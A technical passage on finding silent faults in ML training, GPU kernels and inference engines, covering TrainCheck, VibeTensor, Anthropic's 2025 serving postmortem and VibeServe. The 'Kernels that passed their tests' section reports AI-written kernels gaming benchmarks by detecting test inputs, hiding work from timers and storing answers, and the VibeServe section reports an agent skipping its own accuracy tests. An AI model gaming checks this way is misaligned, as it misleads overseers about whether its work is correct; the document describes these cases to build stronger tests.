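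AdamW also becomes difficult once a framework adds special cases for many GPUs. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a fault of this kind in BLOOM-176B, a model trained on 384 GPUs in 2022. DeepSpeed's optimizer was meant to limit the size of large gradients on every GPU, but for layers that were not split across GPUs, it did so only on the first. The copies of those layers' weights drifted apart for 10 days before anyone noticed. In a small reproduction of the bug, merging the copies after 4,000 steps raised the loss on test text by 4.67%.

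### Tools that look for silent training errors

Jiang, Zhou and colleagues built TrainCheck to detect faults like BLOOM's. It records working example programs as they run and infers rules from them, such as that an optimizer step must change the weights. It then checks new training runs against these rules. Of 20 real silent errors, it caught 18 within one training step of the fault taking effect. Methods that monitored the loss and similar signals caught two.

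TTrace, a comparison tool from Jiang, Fu and colleagues, sets its tolerances by running its single-GPU reference twice, with slightly different inputs. To find the source of an error, it gives each part of both programs the same fresh input, so a mistake in one part can't spread to the next. Of the 14 bugs it found, two scaled the loss incorrectly and two were in code that divides the optimizer's state among GPUs.

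These tools have been tried on a wide range of faults, but not on random samples. Before building TrainCheck, its developers studied 88 silent errors and traced 32% to users' code, 32% to training frameworks, 12% each to mathematical operations and hardware, and 8% to compilers. They chose well-documented cases, so the sample probably overrepresents faults that someone could explain.

Wen and colleagues grouped their 61 problems, which came from training five new models, by what went wrong:

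| What went wrong | Problems | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens, or the choice of tokens that count towards the loss | 12 | 11 |
| Layers under parallelism, packing or different kernels | 14 | 6 |
| Behaviour at particular sequence lengths | 9 | 1 |
| Optimizer updates | 7 | 4 |
| State after resuming from a checkpoint | 5 | 5 |
| Conversion between checkpoint formats | 10 | 5 |
| Starting or running jobs on several machines | 4 | 0 |

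In one case, the framework left the token that ends a reply out of the loss, so GLM-5.3-Flash did not learn when to stop. Checks of individual parts were the first to catch 29 of the 32 silent problems. Runs of the full training recipe were the first to catch only one, and at least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed.

Compilers and kernels remain harder to cover. TrainCheck can't analyse code that PyTorch has compiled or see inside kernels written in lower-level languages. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (2026) notes that most research on such bugs has dealt with users' code and libraries and neglected compilers.

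### Who checks the detector?

TrainCheck would probably have missed the accumulation error. It stores a short fingerprint of each tensor, which shows whether two tensors are equal but not whether a loss of 1.50 should be 1.01. It also learns from example programs, and programs that used the faulty Trainer would have contained the same mistake. One of the two bugs it missed was closely related to this error. In that bug, a trainer miscounted its steps when accumulation was on and stopped early.

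Comparison with a correct reference could have caught the error. Wen and colleagues recompute the loss and the optimizer's update independently of the code under test. But before October 2024, an engineer writing such a reference might well have averaged the averages, as the forum reply recommended. An AI system that writes both the training code and the reference could likewise make the same mistake in both.

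Somebody also has to interpret the alarms. When a user's model stopped learning, TrainCheck reported 100 broken rules, of which 52 were relevant. Its developers used these alarms to work out that the user had created the optimizer before another library replaced the model's weights, so the optimizer was updating weights the model no longer used. Someone who didn't know what an optimizer step should do would have struggled to work this out.

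At Amazon, a coding agent already runs the checks, and a human reviewer approves its plans and confirms each problem. Wen and colleagues are moving towards full automation. Checking with an agent is a better use of time than a rebuild test for finding faults, since no team could rebuild three frameworks for five models. People then need to rebuild less code, but their understanding of the reference becomes more important.

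Loss averaging and AdamW are therefore good choices for a rebuild. Engineers could write both in a day, and the laboratory could then use their code as the detector's reference. The examiners could also plant a fault in a small training run and ask the engineers to find it from the detector's report. The exercise should also include the single-GPU version of Muon. The distributed version needs only a boundary check against the single-GPU version, unless the laboratory wrote the distributed code itself.

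## VibeTensor: a runtime and GPU kernels written by AI agents

VibeTensor is a small alternative to PyTorch that AI coding agents wrote for Nvidia in about two months. Nvidia published it in January 2026. It is a runtime, the software that stores tensors, works out gradients, manages the GPU's memory and starts the kernels. People set the goals and priorities, but *VibeTensor* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that nobody reviewed individual changes or ran the tests by hand. The agents ran the tests and kept a change if it passed.

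| Component | Lines of code, without blank lines |
|---|---|
| Core runtime, in C++ and CUDA | 63,543 |
| Kernel suite | 55,882 |
| Tests | 53,955 |
| Plugins | 17,500 |
| Python interface | 9,016 |
| JavaScript interface | 2,010 |

That makes about 202,000 lines, 24 times as many as nanochat has. At five seconds a line, reading them all would take seven working weeks.

The agents wrote the tests as well as the code, so the same misunderstanding could have ended up in both. As a partial safeguard, they compared selected operations with PyTorch, which people had written independently. They also reviewed one another's changes for missing cases and unsafe patterns, and usually added a small test when something broke.

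Xu and colleagues then used VibeTensor to train three small models: one that reverses sequences, one that classifies images and one that imitates Shakespeare. The loss fell in much the same way as with PyTorch. This is reassuring but weak evidence that VibeTensor works correctly, since the loss also fell in SmolLM3's faulty run. Training took 1.7 to 6.2 times as long as with PyTorch. On an H100, for example, one training step of the Shakespeare model took 80.62 milliseconds with VibeTensor and 13.94 with PyTorch. Xu and colleagues had not tuned VibeTensor for speed, and they advise against using it in production.

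### What a GPU kernel does

Attention is a good example of a kernel's work. For each token, the model compares a query with the keys of other tokens to get scores. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, then uses them to average the tokens' values:

O = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here d is the length of each query, and softmax divides e to the power of each score by the sum of all those powers. If a token has scores of 0 and 1, the weights are 1/(1 + e) and e/(1 + e), or 0.27 and 0.73. With values of 10 and 20, the output is 17.3.

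An engineer can write this in a few lines of PyTorch, but the simple version stores every score in the GPU's main memory. For 8,192 tokens, that is 67 million scores for each attention head. FlashAttention, the standard fast method, works through the tokens in blocks small enough for the GPU's fast on-chip memory and keeps only running totals. With one token per block, the example goes like this:

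1. The score of 0 comes first. The highest score so far is 0, the sum of the weights is 1, and the weighted total is 10.
2. The next score, 1, is a new maximum. The kernel multiplies both old totals by e⁰⁻¹, or 0.368, and then adds the new token. The sum of the weights becomes 0.368 + 1 = 1.368, and the weighted total becomes 3.68 + 20 = 23.68.
3. The kernel divides 23.68 by 1.368 and gets 17.3, as before.

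Subtracting the highest score keeps the powers of e from becoming too large to store. If the programmer forgot to rescale the old totals, the result would be 30/2 = 15, which is wrong but not obviously so.

Most of the code in a fast kernel moves data and keeps the chip busy. *AVO* (2026) reports that the best attention kernels on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs give different groups of threads different jobs, such as multiplying matrices. A reader has to track what all the groups are doing at once and when each may use a piece of memory. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes an agent-written FlashAttention for Blackwell that takes about 10,200 lines, more than all of nanochat, for the forward calculation alone.

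This code also becomes outdated quickly. *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026) notes that the best block size depends on how much on-chip memory a GPU has, and that FlashAttention-3's gains from 8-bit arithmetic are not available on Nvidia's Ampere or older GPUs.

VibeTensor's kernel suite shows how uneven the results of agents' work can be. Xu and colleagues compared it with PyTorch on an H100:

| Operation | Speed relative to PyTorch |
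|---|---|
| RMSNorm, which divides a list of numbers by its typical size | 6.3 |
| Rotation that marks a token's position | 5.3 |
| Attention in a training run like nanochat's, forward | 1.54 |
| The same, backward | 1.26 |
| LayerNorm, a related way of rescaling numbers | 1.06 |
| Attention on small batches of prompts, forward | 0.67 |
| The same, backward | 0.66 |

The same attention kernel was 50% faster than PyTorch in training but a third slower in another setting. Someone who measured only training would have concluded that the kernel was better than PyTorch's in general.

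### Four bugs

Xu and colleagues describe four faults from the development of VibeTensor, two of which were easy to notice. In one of these, a kernel crashed because the agents had passed it too many separate arguments, including strides, which specify how far apart a tensor's entries are in memory. The fix was to simplify the way the program calls the kernel and add tests for launching it.

In the other case, a kernel failed to compile because it needed more than 48 KB of on-chip memory. A block of 128 × 128 32-bit numbers alone takes 64 KB. The agents made the block size adjustable and added a compile-time check.

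A mistake in the logarithms was more dangerous, because the kernel ran and returned plausible numbers. GPUs calculate powers of 2 faster than powers of e, so fast kernels often use the identity

eˢ = 2^(s × log₂e), where log₂e ≈ 1.443

The simplest mistake is to leave out the multiplication. The scores 0 and 1 then give 2⁰ = 1 and 2¹ = 2, so the weights are 0.33 and 0.67 instead of 0.27 and 0.73, and the output in the example falls from 17.3 to 16.7.

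A differential test against PyTorch catches this easily if the scores differ enough. With scores of 0 and 0.01, the larger weight should be 0.5025, but the faulty kernel gives 0.5017, and a normal tolerance for 16-bit numbers would allow that difference. If all the scores are equal, there is no difference. Anyone writing such a test therefore has to think about the inputs as well as the tolerance.

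Training might never reveal the mistake, because a model trained with the faulty kernel could learn to produce scores 1.44 times as large, which would cancel the error exactly. Problems would start when the finished model was served with a different kernel that used the correct formula.

The remaining fault made the loss diverge after many training steps. The program reused GPU memory for gradient accumulation without first setting it to zero. Suppose two pieces of a batch have gradients of 0.1 and 0.2 for some weight. Their sum should be 0.3, but if the memory still holds 0.4 from an earlier calculation, the program gets 0.7. Fresh memory may contain zeros, so a one-step test can pass. The agents added tests that run for several steps. A quicker check would be to fill the memory with NaN first, as Wen and colleagues at Amazon did with weights. Any value the program failed to clear would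 then immediately make the sum NaN.

### The "Frankenstein" effect

Some of VibeTensor's parts work well alone but badly together, which Xu and colleagues call a "Frankenstein" effect. Their example is a lock that allows only one backward calculation at a time in the whole program. The lock is a sensible precaution because it prevents calculations from waiting for each other forever, but it also makes unrelated calculations queue, leaving the GPU idle. Testing the lock and the kernels separately would show that the lock is safe and the kernels are fast, but it wouldn't reveal this delay.

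It is unclear how much of VibeTensor's slowness comes from this effect. Most of the kernel suite ran under PyTorch, so the fast kernel results and the slow training results come largely from different software.

*FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that good parts can combine badly. It tested five kernel-writing agents on 11 real models and the 133 smaller tasks that make them up, which build on one another from single operations to fused operations and whole layers. Of the agents' best kernels for whole layers, 37% stopped working correctly when they ran on top of the same agents' lower-level kernels. When the agents wrote the layers after the lower-level kernels were final, they produced 80 correct ones instead of 45.

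Speedups also shrank in complete models, where kernels that were 1.6 to 6.6 times faster in isolation gave an overall speedup of at most 1.25 times. This is partly because each operation is only a share of a model's running time. If an operation takes a fifth of that time, making it 6.6 times faster makes the model only 1.2 times faster. But only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly in the complete models without changes. In a talk, *Agents need abstractions too*, Wang and Kasikci also say that agents can patch a kernel but cannot, on their own, build a serving system that keeps working under load.

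Testing one layer at a time is still useful, since checks of individual parts were the first to catch nearly all the silent problems at Amazon. But a rebuild test should end with a run that combines all the rebuilt layers, and engineers should finish the lower layers before they write the ones above.

### AI-written kernels in production

Meta already uses agents to write kernels for the models that choose advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *KernelEvolve* (2025), by a team at Meta, describes a system in which language models write a kernel, run it on the target chip, analyze where it spends its time and try again. Meta says the system produces kernels for hundreds of models, which billions of people use every day. The reported speedups range from 1.25 to 17 times, and kernel development takes hours instead of weeks.

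Meta's reasons for automating kernel writing are also reasons against a large rebuild. An expert needs two to eight weeks to write a fast version of one kernel for one type of chip, and new chips arrive every 12 to 18 months and make the old versions obsolete. Meta has more than 8,000 kernels in Triton, a language easier to write than CUDA. At two weeks each, rewriting them for one new chip would take one engineer about 300 years.

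Every KernelEvolve kernel comes with a plain PyTorch reference version, and a kernel that fails the differential test against it scores zero. Meta reports that the generated kernels were correct in all 480 combinations of operation and chip that it tried, though the strength of that evidence depends on the tests.

### Kernels that passed their tests

*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (Fountoulakis, Melnichenko and colleagues, 2026) examines five kernels that passed every test in a public contest in the summer of 2026. The contest was for fast QR factorisation, which splits a matrix into two simpler ones. Competitors could use AI agents, and at least one of the five kernels came from someone who used them and was new to QR. The winning kernel ran 107 times faster than the contest's baseline, which calls Nvidia's own routine.

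Fountoulakis and colleagues ran the five kernels on 1,050 new cases, using the contest's input generator and checker. The winner failed 155, the other four failed 46, 327, 3 and 357, and the baseline passed them all.

Four of the five kernels contained code that detected the contest's test matrices. One checked four matrices in a batch and, if they matched a known pattern, processed only 768 of their 1,024 columns. The kernel with three failures used its own fast methods for some inputs and a standard routine for the rest. Every output that Fountoulakis and colleagues could trace to the standard routine was correct.

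Generated kernels have also exploited flaws in speed tests. A GPU can run several queues of work, called streams, at the same time. If a timer measures only the main stream, a kernel that runs its work in another stream appears to finish almost immediately. In an early version of *CUDA-L1* (2025), a system that trains a model to write faster kernels, 82 of 250 kernels did this and produced a false speedup of 18 times. Earlier that year, the newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that kernels from the company Sakana had sometimes bypassed the correctness check through a flaw in the evaluation code.

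*SOL-ExecBench* (2026) reports that 589 submissions (14.5%) exploited the test. The most common trick, found in 259 kernels, was to calculate in a less precise format and convert the answer back. Others replaced the timing function, or stored the correct answers during the accuracy check and returned them during the speed test. The loss of precision matters most for training, because such a kernel does run faster and can pass if the tolerance is loose.

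Better tests help a great deal. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) describes a stricter version of a popular benchmark, with hidden input types. An audit confirmed six cheats among 453 kernels that passed these tests and still seemed faster than PyTorch. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) recommends running each kernel inside a real serving framework, with the timer and the accuracy check in separate programs that the kernel cannot reach.

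The tests themselves can be wrong. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) lists ten measurement errors in 19 experiments. In one, a missing random seed gave the new kernel and the reference different weights, so their outputs could not have matched. Two of the errors hid real improvements. Running a known-good, hand-written kernel through the whole test exposed four of the ten.

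Some faults are unrelated to the tolerance. *A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes a common one, in which a kernel replaces NaN or infinity with an ordinary number. Training should stop or raise an alarm when such a value appears, but the replacement lets it continue with corrupted data. The test therefore has to include NaN and infinity in its inputs and require them to reach the output.

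A differential test with carefully chosen inputs can be accurate. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) describes one that caught all nine faulty kernels in a small collection and passed all 15 correct ones. So most kernel faults can be found without a human expert inspecting the code, but somebody has to know what the test should contain.

### A training failure without a coding error

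For more than two years, people reported that training GPT-2 with FlashAttention in BF16, a 16-bit format with eight significant binary digits, could fail. The loss fell for several thousand steps and then rose sharply. *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails* (Qiu and Yao, 2025) traced the failure to rounding.

They first recorded the exact order of the training batches in a failed run, so that they could repeat it. Then they changed one thing at a time:

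1. They turned off the division into blocks. Training still failed, so the blocks were not the cause.
2. They replaced FlashAttention with ordinary attention in the second layer only. Training became stable.
3. They went back to FlashAttention but calculated its output in a 32-bit format. Training was stable again.
4. They narrowed this down to one step, the multiplication of the unnormalised weights by the values. Doing only that step in 32 bits was enough.

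The error starts when two or more scores tie for the highest. After the kernel subtracts the maximum, each has a weight of e⁰ = 1. In the part of the model that failed, the values were mostly negative. Adding two of these values can give a sum exactly halfway between two BF16 numbers. Small negative contributions from other tokens then push the sum just past halfway, so it rounds to the more negative number. In one of Qiu and Yao's examples, the true sum was −4.70399 and the stored result was −4.71875.

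Most of the large errors were negative. An error of 0.015 would not have mattered if the next one had been as likely to be positive. For each token, the backward calculation multiplies the output by its gradient and adds up the products to get a number called δ. The gradients in the affected positions were also negative, so the errors made δ too large. This pushed the query weights in almost the same direction at every step until training collapsed.

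Qiu and Yao fix this by subtracting a different number when there is a tie, so that no weight is exactly 1. In exact arithmetic, softmax gives the same result whatever number the kernel subtracts from all the scores. With the change, a small GPT-2 trained for 600,000 steps without failing. Qiu and Yao studied only GPT-2 models, so the same cause may not explain failures in larger models or in 8-bit formats.

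### Rebuild the fast kernel, or only the reference?

A laboratory could ask its engineers to write a fast attention kernel, or only a slow reference implementation and a differential test that checks the laboratory's existing kernel against it.

The differential test would miss the GPT-2 failure. BF16 numbers between 4 and 8 are 1/32 apart, so correct rounding can cause an error of up to 1/64, or 0.0156. The error in the example was smaller than that, so any reasonable tolerance would accept it.

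But engineers who rebuilt the fast kernel would probably have missed the problem too, because the kernel did what its specification required. Their version would follow the same formula, round in the same places and fail after the same few thousand steps.

A better differential test could have found it. The test can measure the average signed error as well as the size of the errors. If rounding errors are spread evenly between −0.0156 and 0.0156, their average over 10,000 outputs should be within about 0.0002 of zero. If half of the errors are close to −0.0156 and the rest are close to zero, the average is about −0.008, far outside that range. The inputs would have to include tied scores and mostly negative values, which few people would have thought of before 2025. Oliaro and colleagues have a more general solution for some operations. They save tensors from a running model and use them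 as test inputs. A laboratory could do the same with tensors from a training run.

The reference also made the diagnosis possible. Qiu and Yao found the cause by putting ordinary attention into one layer and 32-bit arithmetic into one step at a time. People who have written a reference, including its backward calculation, can diagnose the next failure the same way.

The strongest argument for rebuilding a fast kernel is that a laboratory couldn't keep its service running on the reference implementation if it lost confidence in its existing fast kernel. With a million tokens of context, ordinary attention would need a trillion scores per head, which take up two terabytes even in a 16-bit format.

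That replacement would not need to be as fast as possible. VibeTensor's Triton kernel reached two-thirds of FlashAttention's speed in its worst reported case, without using the newest chips' special features. An AI system wrote that kernel, so it doesn't show how long a person would need. Still, writing a block-by-block attention kernel in Triton is a much smaller task than writing 10,000 lines of CUDA. Doing so would also test whether engineers understand the running totals, which have stayed the same through several generations of GPU.

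For kernels, it therefore makes sense to have people rebuild the slow reference for the most important operations, forward and backward, and the differential test. For attention only, they should also write the block-by-block version in Triton. The production kernels need only a boundary check against the reference, with new inputs every time, followed by a short training run with all of them enabled.

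## Anthropic's serving faults of 2025: the inference engine

Once a model is in service, its kernels run inside an inference engine, alongside a lot of other code that can fail without raising an alarm. In August and September 2025, three separate faults in Anthropic's serving software made some of Claude's answers worse. Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic at first couldn't distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback, and didn't open an investigation until late that month. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes the faults in more detail than companies usually give about their production systems.

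### From a question to a token

When a visitor asks when the ferry leaves, the router picks a server for the question. A large service has separate pools of servers for different models, chips and lengths of text, so the router has to choose the right pool as well as a free server.

On that server, the scheduler selects which requests the chip processes together at each step. In many engines, a new request can join as soon as another finishes, so the group keeps changing. This saves time, but the engine must track each request's positions separately, or one user's text could affect another user's answer.

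The key-value cache stores the keys and values that attention has computed for earlier tokens. Without it, the engine would process the whole conversation again for every new token. The cache is large even for a small model. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each with eight key-value heads of 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, the keys and values for one token take up 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes, or 128 KB, so a prompt of 32,000 tokens needs about 4 GB.

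Next comes model execution, which runs the kernels and gives every possible next token a score. Sampling turns the scores into probabilities and picks one token:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ/T) / Σ e^(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature. A low temperature makes the most likely tokens even more likely, and at zero the engine picks the token with the highest score. At other temperatures it samples a token, usually after discarding unlikely ones. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. If "nine" has a probability of 0.6, "ten" 0.25 and "noon" 0.1, a p of 0.9 keeps only these three. Anthropic typically sets p to 0.99 or 0.999.

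### Three faults at once

| Fault | Part of the engine | Began in 2025 | Models | Fix or rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Router | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| Wrong characters appeared in answers | Model execution or sampling | 25 August | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| The likeliest token disappeared | Sampling | 25 or 26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4 September for Haiku 3.5, 12 September for Opus 3 |

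The router sent some short requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for an upcoming version with a context window of one million tokens. At first this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the fault affected 16%. Anthropic does not explain why these servers gave worse answers.

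About 30% of the people who used Claude Code in this period had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even a misrouting rate of 0.8% can affect many people, because someone who sends 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one misrouted message if the router treated each message independently. Anthropic's router instead tended to send follow-up messages to the same server, so some users got many bad answers in a row while others noticed nothing.

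The wrong characters came from a misconfiguration on servers with TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimization occasionally gave a high probability to a token that made no sense in context, so an answer in English might contain a Thai greeting, or a program might contain an obvious syntax error. Anthropic doesn't say which step went wrong, so the fault could have been in model execution or in sampling.

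### How two chips can lose the likeliest token

The sampling fault came from rounding. Anthropic's models calculate next-token probabilities in the 16-bit BF16 format, but the part of a TPU that does this arithmetic works natively with 32-bit numbers. XLA, the compiler that translates the program into TPU instructions, may therefore keep some calculations in 32 bits to save time. The setting xla_allow_excess_precision permits this by default.

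Extra precision can cause problems if only some of the calculations have it. Anthropic's models are too big for one chip, so several chips must exchange data to find the most probable tokens. In a simplified example, chip 0 holds "nine", with a score of 10.02, and chip 1 holds "ten", with a score of 10.01. Between 8 and 16, BF16 numbers are 0.0625 apart, so both scores round to 10.0.

1. Chip 1 compares the scores in 32 bits. "Nine" wins, so chip 1 drops "ten".
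2. Chip 0 compares the rounded scores, which tie. Its rule for ties picks the token with the lower number, which happens to be "ten", so chip 0 drops "nine".
3. Both tokens are gone. The engine picks the next best one, perhaps "noon" with a score of 8.5.

At a temperature of 1, "nine" was 4.6 (e^1.52) times as probable as "noon". The visitor got a fluent answer with the wrong time.

### The workaround that hid another bug

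In December 2024, Anthropic noticed that its TPU code sometimes dropped the most probable token when the temperature was zero, and its engineers added a workaround. By 11 August 2025, they had traced the problem to mixed-precision arithmetic and written a small program that reproduced it. Later that month, they deployed rewritten sampling code that fixed the precision problem, and they removed the workaround because they believed it was no longer needed.

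But the workaround had also been hiding a bug in the compiled version of approximate top-k, an operation that finds the most probable tokens quickly by allowing small errors. A common method splits the scores into groups and keeps only the best of each. For example, the groups (9, 4), (7, 8), (2, 1) and (5, 3) leave 9, 8, 2 and 5. The top three are then 9, 8 and 5, while the true top three are 9, 8 and 7. This method can miss a lower-ranked token, but never the highest, because the highest score overall is also the highest in its group. Anthropic likewise expected errors only among the least probable tokens.

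The compiled operation sometimes returned completely wrong results, and could also lose the top token. These errors occurred only for certain batch sizes and model configurations. The results also depended on which operations ran before and after it, and on whether engineers had debugging tools switched on. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. The code gave correct results on ordinary processors.

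Anthropic confirmed the bug only for Haiku 3.5. Users' complaints about Opus 3 were consistent with it. The engineers could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4 but rolled back the change there as a precaution. They then switched to exact top-k, having found during the investigation that it was no longer as slow as it used to be.

### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Before a change reaches everyone, Anthropic runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, checks some answers by hand, and releases the change to a small group. These checks did not reveal the faults. Anthropic says this was partly because its evaluations were too noisy, and partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a wrong token in the middle of an answer may not change the final result.

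Noise in a benchmark score can hide misrouted requests. Suppose a model answers 80% of 1,000 questions correctly. The standard error of this score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of the questions go to the wrong server and all of them get wrong answers, the score falls by only 0.64 points. In the worst hour, when 16% were misrouted, a fall from 80% to 70% on those questions would lower the score by 1.6 points, only slightly more than the standard error. A log of which pool handled each of the 1,000 requests would show about eight misrouted requests at the lower rate, and even one would be enough to fail a test.

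Anthropic also ran its regular evaluations on its systems but did not run them continuously on the live service, as it now promises to do. An evaluation sent straight to a correctly configured server cannot detect a fault in the router.

The overlap between the three faults made them harder to diagnose, because they produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms. When complaints jumped on 29 August, the engineers did not immediately suspect an ordinary load-balancing change. Privacy rules also limited their access to users' conversations, especially those that users had not reported.

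### A supplier's bug and a laboratory's change

The top-k bug was in the compiler, which Anthropic did not write, but a change to Anthropic's own sampling code exposed it. Testing the compiler only when the supplier releases a new version would therefore not have been enough. A laboratory has to repeat its boundary checks whenever its own code starts to use the supplier's software differently, which can happen when it removes a workaround.

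As a simple check, engineers could have run the sampling code on a TPU and on an ordinary processor with the same scores, and required the most probable token to be in both results. They would have needed to test every batch size used in production. They would also have needed to compile the whole sampling program exactly as the live service does, with debugging off, because a test of top-k alone might have passed.

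Understanding the sampler helped Anthropic produce a short example of the bug for the compiler's developers and replace the operation in the meantime. Rebuilding the sampler would develop that understanding. Whoever wrote the specification for the rebuild would also have to explain why the engine used an approximation, which might have led someone to measure the exact version again sooner. Rebuilding the compiler would be an enormous job and would probably not have helped Anthropic that week.

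### When the engine takes part in training

An inference engine can also damage the model's weights during reinforcement learning. The engine generates answers, and a separate training program recalculates the probability of every token before updating the weights. Both programs use the same weights, so the probabilities should be equal, but they can differ because the programs often round numbers in different places.

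*Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) studied this with vLLM, a widely used open-source inference engine, and Hugging Face's Transformers library. Let R stand for rounding to BF16, and let f and g be two consecutive operations. If each has its own kernel, the result is R(g(R(f(x)))). A compiler can fuse them into one kernel that keeps the intermediate number in 32 bits, which gives R(g(f(x))). Suppose f(x) is 10.02 and g adds 0.02. With separate kernels, 10.02 rounds to 10.0, and adding 0.02 and rounding again gives 10.0. The fused kernel gets 10.04, which rounds to 10.0625.

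Ke and his co-authors first switched compilation on or off in each program. Training stayed stable when both programs used compilation or neither did. When only one used it, accuracy rose and then collapsed.

They then left vLLM unchanged and changed the training program's rounding to match it in three places, including the rotation that marks a token's position. With the default settings, training collapsed for all four Qwen models they tried. Matching the rounding in all three places prevented this, as did matching it in the rotation alone, which added about 1% to 2% to the training calculation time.

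The differences were tiny for each token, but they added up over a long answer. For one model, the logarithm of a token's probability was on average 0.00065 higher in vLLM than in the training program. Over an average answer of about 5,600 tokens, that adds up to about 3.65, so vLLM would assign a typical answer about 39 times (e^3.65) the probability that the training program did. The learning method limits how far each update can move a token's probability, but it calculates both the old and new probabilities with the training program, so the limit does not correct the difference.

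Aligning all three places still left a factor of about 15, but training no longer collapsed. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some places do more harm than errors in others. They tested only two sets of mathematics problems and one family of models, so the repair may not work elsewhere.

Researchers disagree about the underlying cause. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes the mismatch to BF16 itself. Switching to FP16, a 16-bit format with steps one-eighth the size, almost eliminated it. In FP16, 10.01 and 10.02 remain different numbers. But Ke's team also restored stability by switching off compilation in vLLM, without making the training program more precise. *Beyond Precision* (2026) treats the collapse as a problem of optimization that develops during training, and prevents it by changing the learning rate when answers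 suddenly become longer.

These explanations are partly compatible. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) isolated the numerical differences from other causes and found that they can by themselves make training collapse. This is good evidence that they can start the problem, although the learning rate may determine whether it escalates.

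An answer can look fine even when its probabilities are wrong enough to matter. If a laboratory uses reinforcement learning for safety training, a fault in the inference engine could weaken that training too. Examiners should therefore compare the engine's probability for every token with the model code's and, as with attention kernels, check the average signed difference. A stricter test could require the probabilities to match exactly. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) reports bit-for-bit identical probabilities from vLLM on four GPUs and a training program that did not split the model's matrices.

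### Serving systems written by agents

AI agents can now write an entire inference engine. *VibeServe* (Kamahori, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that builds one for a particular model, chip and type of request. The user supplies the weights, a slow reference implementation, an accuracy checker and a speed benchmark.

One agent keeps a list of possible improvements and chooses which to try next. An Implementer agent writes the code. An Accuracy Judge runs the user's checker and reads the changes for signs of cheating, such as stored answers to known prompts. If the code passes, a Performance Evaluator measures its speed and suggests what to try next. The Implementer cannot edit the checker or the reference.

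Without this separation, a single agent doing all the work repeatedly skipped its own accuracy tests, and after 35 hours its engine produced only 617 tokens a second. The full system reached about 10,000 tokens a second in 25 hours.

VibeServe's engine matched vLLM's throughput on Llama 3.1 8B with one H100 and beat that of SGLang, another popular open-source engine, by 5%. Its time to first token was within 5% of vLLM's. Existing engines were already heavily optimized for this model and GPU. The run cost about $744 at list prices.

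The gains were larger on unusual tasks:

| Task | Compared with | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Editing code when the user supplies a likely answer | vLLM | 5.95 |
| Sharing a prompt of 32,000 tokens in a model with two kinds of memory | vLLM | 3.45 |
| Transcribing live speech | A vLLM plugin | 1.69 |
| Writing structured data on a MacBook | Ordinary decoding, one token at a time | 2.6 |
| Generating images on a MacBook | The model's PyTorch code | 6.27 |

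These comparisons are with general-purpose software on tasks that it handles poorly or, for the images, not at all. In a later, harder test, on a 397-billion-weight model and four AMD chips, the agents' own engine was 1.37 times as fast as a version of SGLang that the same agents had optimized for the same 105 hours.

The results depend heavily on the checker, and Kamahori and colleagues call full verification of a serving system an open problem. For the Llama test, the checker compared answers generated at temperature zero with the reference answers. Generation at temperature zero involves no random choice among tokens, so this test could miss a fault in top-p sampling. For the AMD test, at least 1,074 of 1,088 predicted tokens and five complete answers had to match the reference. Up to 14 predictions could therefore differ, and an examiner would want to see how close the competing tokens'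 scores were in those cases.

The key-value cache gave the agents the most trouble in the task with the shared prompt, where the first six attempts failed the accuracy check. *Let AI Agents Write Your Serving Stack with VibeServe* (2026), the developers' own summary, warns that mistakes in this kind of cache silently corrupt the output. Established engines have silent faults too. University of Washington researchers built Ekka, a tool that finds them by comparing an engine's intermediate results with a trusted reference. They reported in June 2026 that it correctly diagnosed 80% of 17 real bugs in vLLM and SGLang at the first attempt. It also found four new bugs, which developers confirmed.

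If agents can write a competitive engine in a day for less than $1,000, a laboratory hardly needs people to write a fast one by hand. But a laboratory that had lost confidence in its AI systems could not rely on them for a replacement. VibeServe also says that the difficult part is now defining correct behaviour, which it leaves to the user.

### A small engine for people to rebuild

People could use PyTorch and the laboratory's existing model code to rebuild a small engine that runs on one GPU and includes a scheduler, a key-value cache and a sampler. The specification could follow VibeServe's library of technical notes for its agents. The entry on batching requires the engine to keep each request's positions separate and to admit new requests only between steps and only when the cache has room. Without the library, the agents got stuck at about 1,100 tokens a second, so it seems reasonable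 to let people consult similar notes, though not existing engine code.

The examiners could run four tests:

1. **Cache.** The engine processes a text one token at a time with the cache. Its probabilities must match those from the model code, which processes the whole text at once.
2. **Batching.** A request must get the same probabilities alone and in a full batch, within tolerance, even as other requests join and leave.
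3. **Top-k.** The most probable token must survive at every batch size.
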